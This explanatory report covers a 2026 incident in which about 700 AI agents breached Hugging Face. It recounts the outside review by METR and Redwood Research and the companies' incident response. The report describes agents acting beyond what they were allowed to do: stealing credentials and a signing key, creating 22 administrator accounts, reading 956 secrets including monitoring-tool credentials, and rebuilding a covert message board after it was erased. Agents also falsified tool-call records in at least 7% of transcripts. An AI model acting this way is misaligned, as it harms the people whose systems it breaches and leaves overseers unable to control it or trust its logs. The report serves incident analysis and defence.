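Hugging Face's first announcement attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gave a similar account. The timeline still referred to "an autonomous AI agent", in a passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

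A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a very different picture. This outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on a shared board, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

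Hugging Face probably couldn't have counted the agents from its own evidence, because they shared credentials and worked through the same outside sandbox. OpenAI had a separate transcript for each agent. The number of agents made little difference to which accounts Hugging Face had to close, but OpenAI had about 700 runs to check for other effects.

On their first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that took steps not yet known. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300, not counting duplicates.

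Wijk and colleagues then estimated how much was missing from their collection of transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the collection captured only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, so several thousand may have no matching action in the transcripts. Sampling the board also can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere.

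Agents had falsified records of tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts. The copy of the message board dates from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the board's server. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents edited the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so the reviewers used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although that model had also taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers caught these errors and expect that there are others. They noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but aren't confident they would have noticed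 it. The figure of 700 is therefore an estimate, but it is much better supported than the early account of a single agent.

In September, outside researchers found more of the agents' traces on the public web. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes over 80,000 pieces of code and data that its researchers reassembled from links the agents had created. Hugging Face confirmed that it already had this material, but it hadn't known about this list of links. The links had stayed online for more than two months, and the data included Hugging Face credentials. The company had revoked those credentials in July, which removed that danger even though it hadn't found every copy.

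### Effects that outlasted the runs

Activity at Hugging Face ended on July 13, but on July 19 a different internal model gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server, which supplied software to agents under test. It didn't have to repeat the earlier break-in because agents from the earlier runs had left a stolen signing key, along with what was needed to use it, in a part of the server's storage that other agents could read. The server still accepted new credentials made with the key.

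Stopping the first agents couldn't have prevented the later access, because the key worked for anyone who had it. Deleting the administrator accounts they had created wouldn't have been enough either, since the new agents could create new credentials, so OpenAI had to replace the key. The reachable set of every agent that could read the storage therefore included anything the key could change. A search limited to the original runs would have missed the later access, though a forward search through the stored files could have found it.

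OpenAI had already replaced the server once, after an earlier compromise. It took the old server offline on July 5, kept a copy of its storage, and started a new server on July 6. The replacement erased the agents' old messages, but by July 8 they had set up another message board.

One possible reason is that an effect of the earlier activity had survived outside the server. OpenAI said that it had trained its research model while agents were using the old message board, and that the training had rewarded some unauthorised communication. A new server doesn't remove what a model has learned. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of the models derived from it. An investigator who lists only files and accounts would miss the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the agents may also have affected.

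### Removing known changes or rebuilding

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed changes they had identified. They stopped six pods (groups of containers that run together) and deleted 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used to exchange messages.

This repairs the parts of the system in the lower bound. It is quick and closes routes that an agent may still be using, but it depends on a complete list. If a search had a 95% chance of finding each of the 22 unauthorised accounts, independently of the others, it would find all of them only about 32% of the time. A single remaining administrator account could be enough to create more.

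OpenAI also began rebuilding the entire compromised cluster, along with its database and storage. This was sensible because agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster and could have altered almost anything in it. A rebuild from clean sources treats everything in that part of the reachable set as changed, so nobody has to know whether there was a 23rd account. It takes more work and causes a longer interruption than undoing only the known changes.

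Even a full rebuild replaces only what is inside the cluster. The agents had also read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. A copied secret still works after a rebuild, so OpenAI had to treat all 956 as known to the agents.

Hugging Face combined the two approaches. In its first announcement, it said it had replaced the credentials it knew were affected and had begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised nodes. If it left the other nodes in the same clusters as they were, it was relying on its logs and checks to rule out changes there.

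### The limits of the outside review

Outsiders have checked only part of these findings. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review therefore did not cover the renewed administrator access on July 19. The agreed period formally began on June 26, but nearly all the data the reviewers saw was from July 7 or later.

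The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company. They could request data but couldn't search its systems directly, and they had no access to the research model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

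The review therefore supports the count of about 700 agents much more than it supports the figure of 41 workers or the finding about the substituted image. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. noze noted that Hugging Face's timeline had no independent forensic confirmation when it came out. A later reviewer would have to rely on whatever logs and disk copies the two companies kept, because rebuilding the machines removed the evidence left on them.
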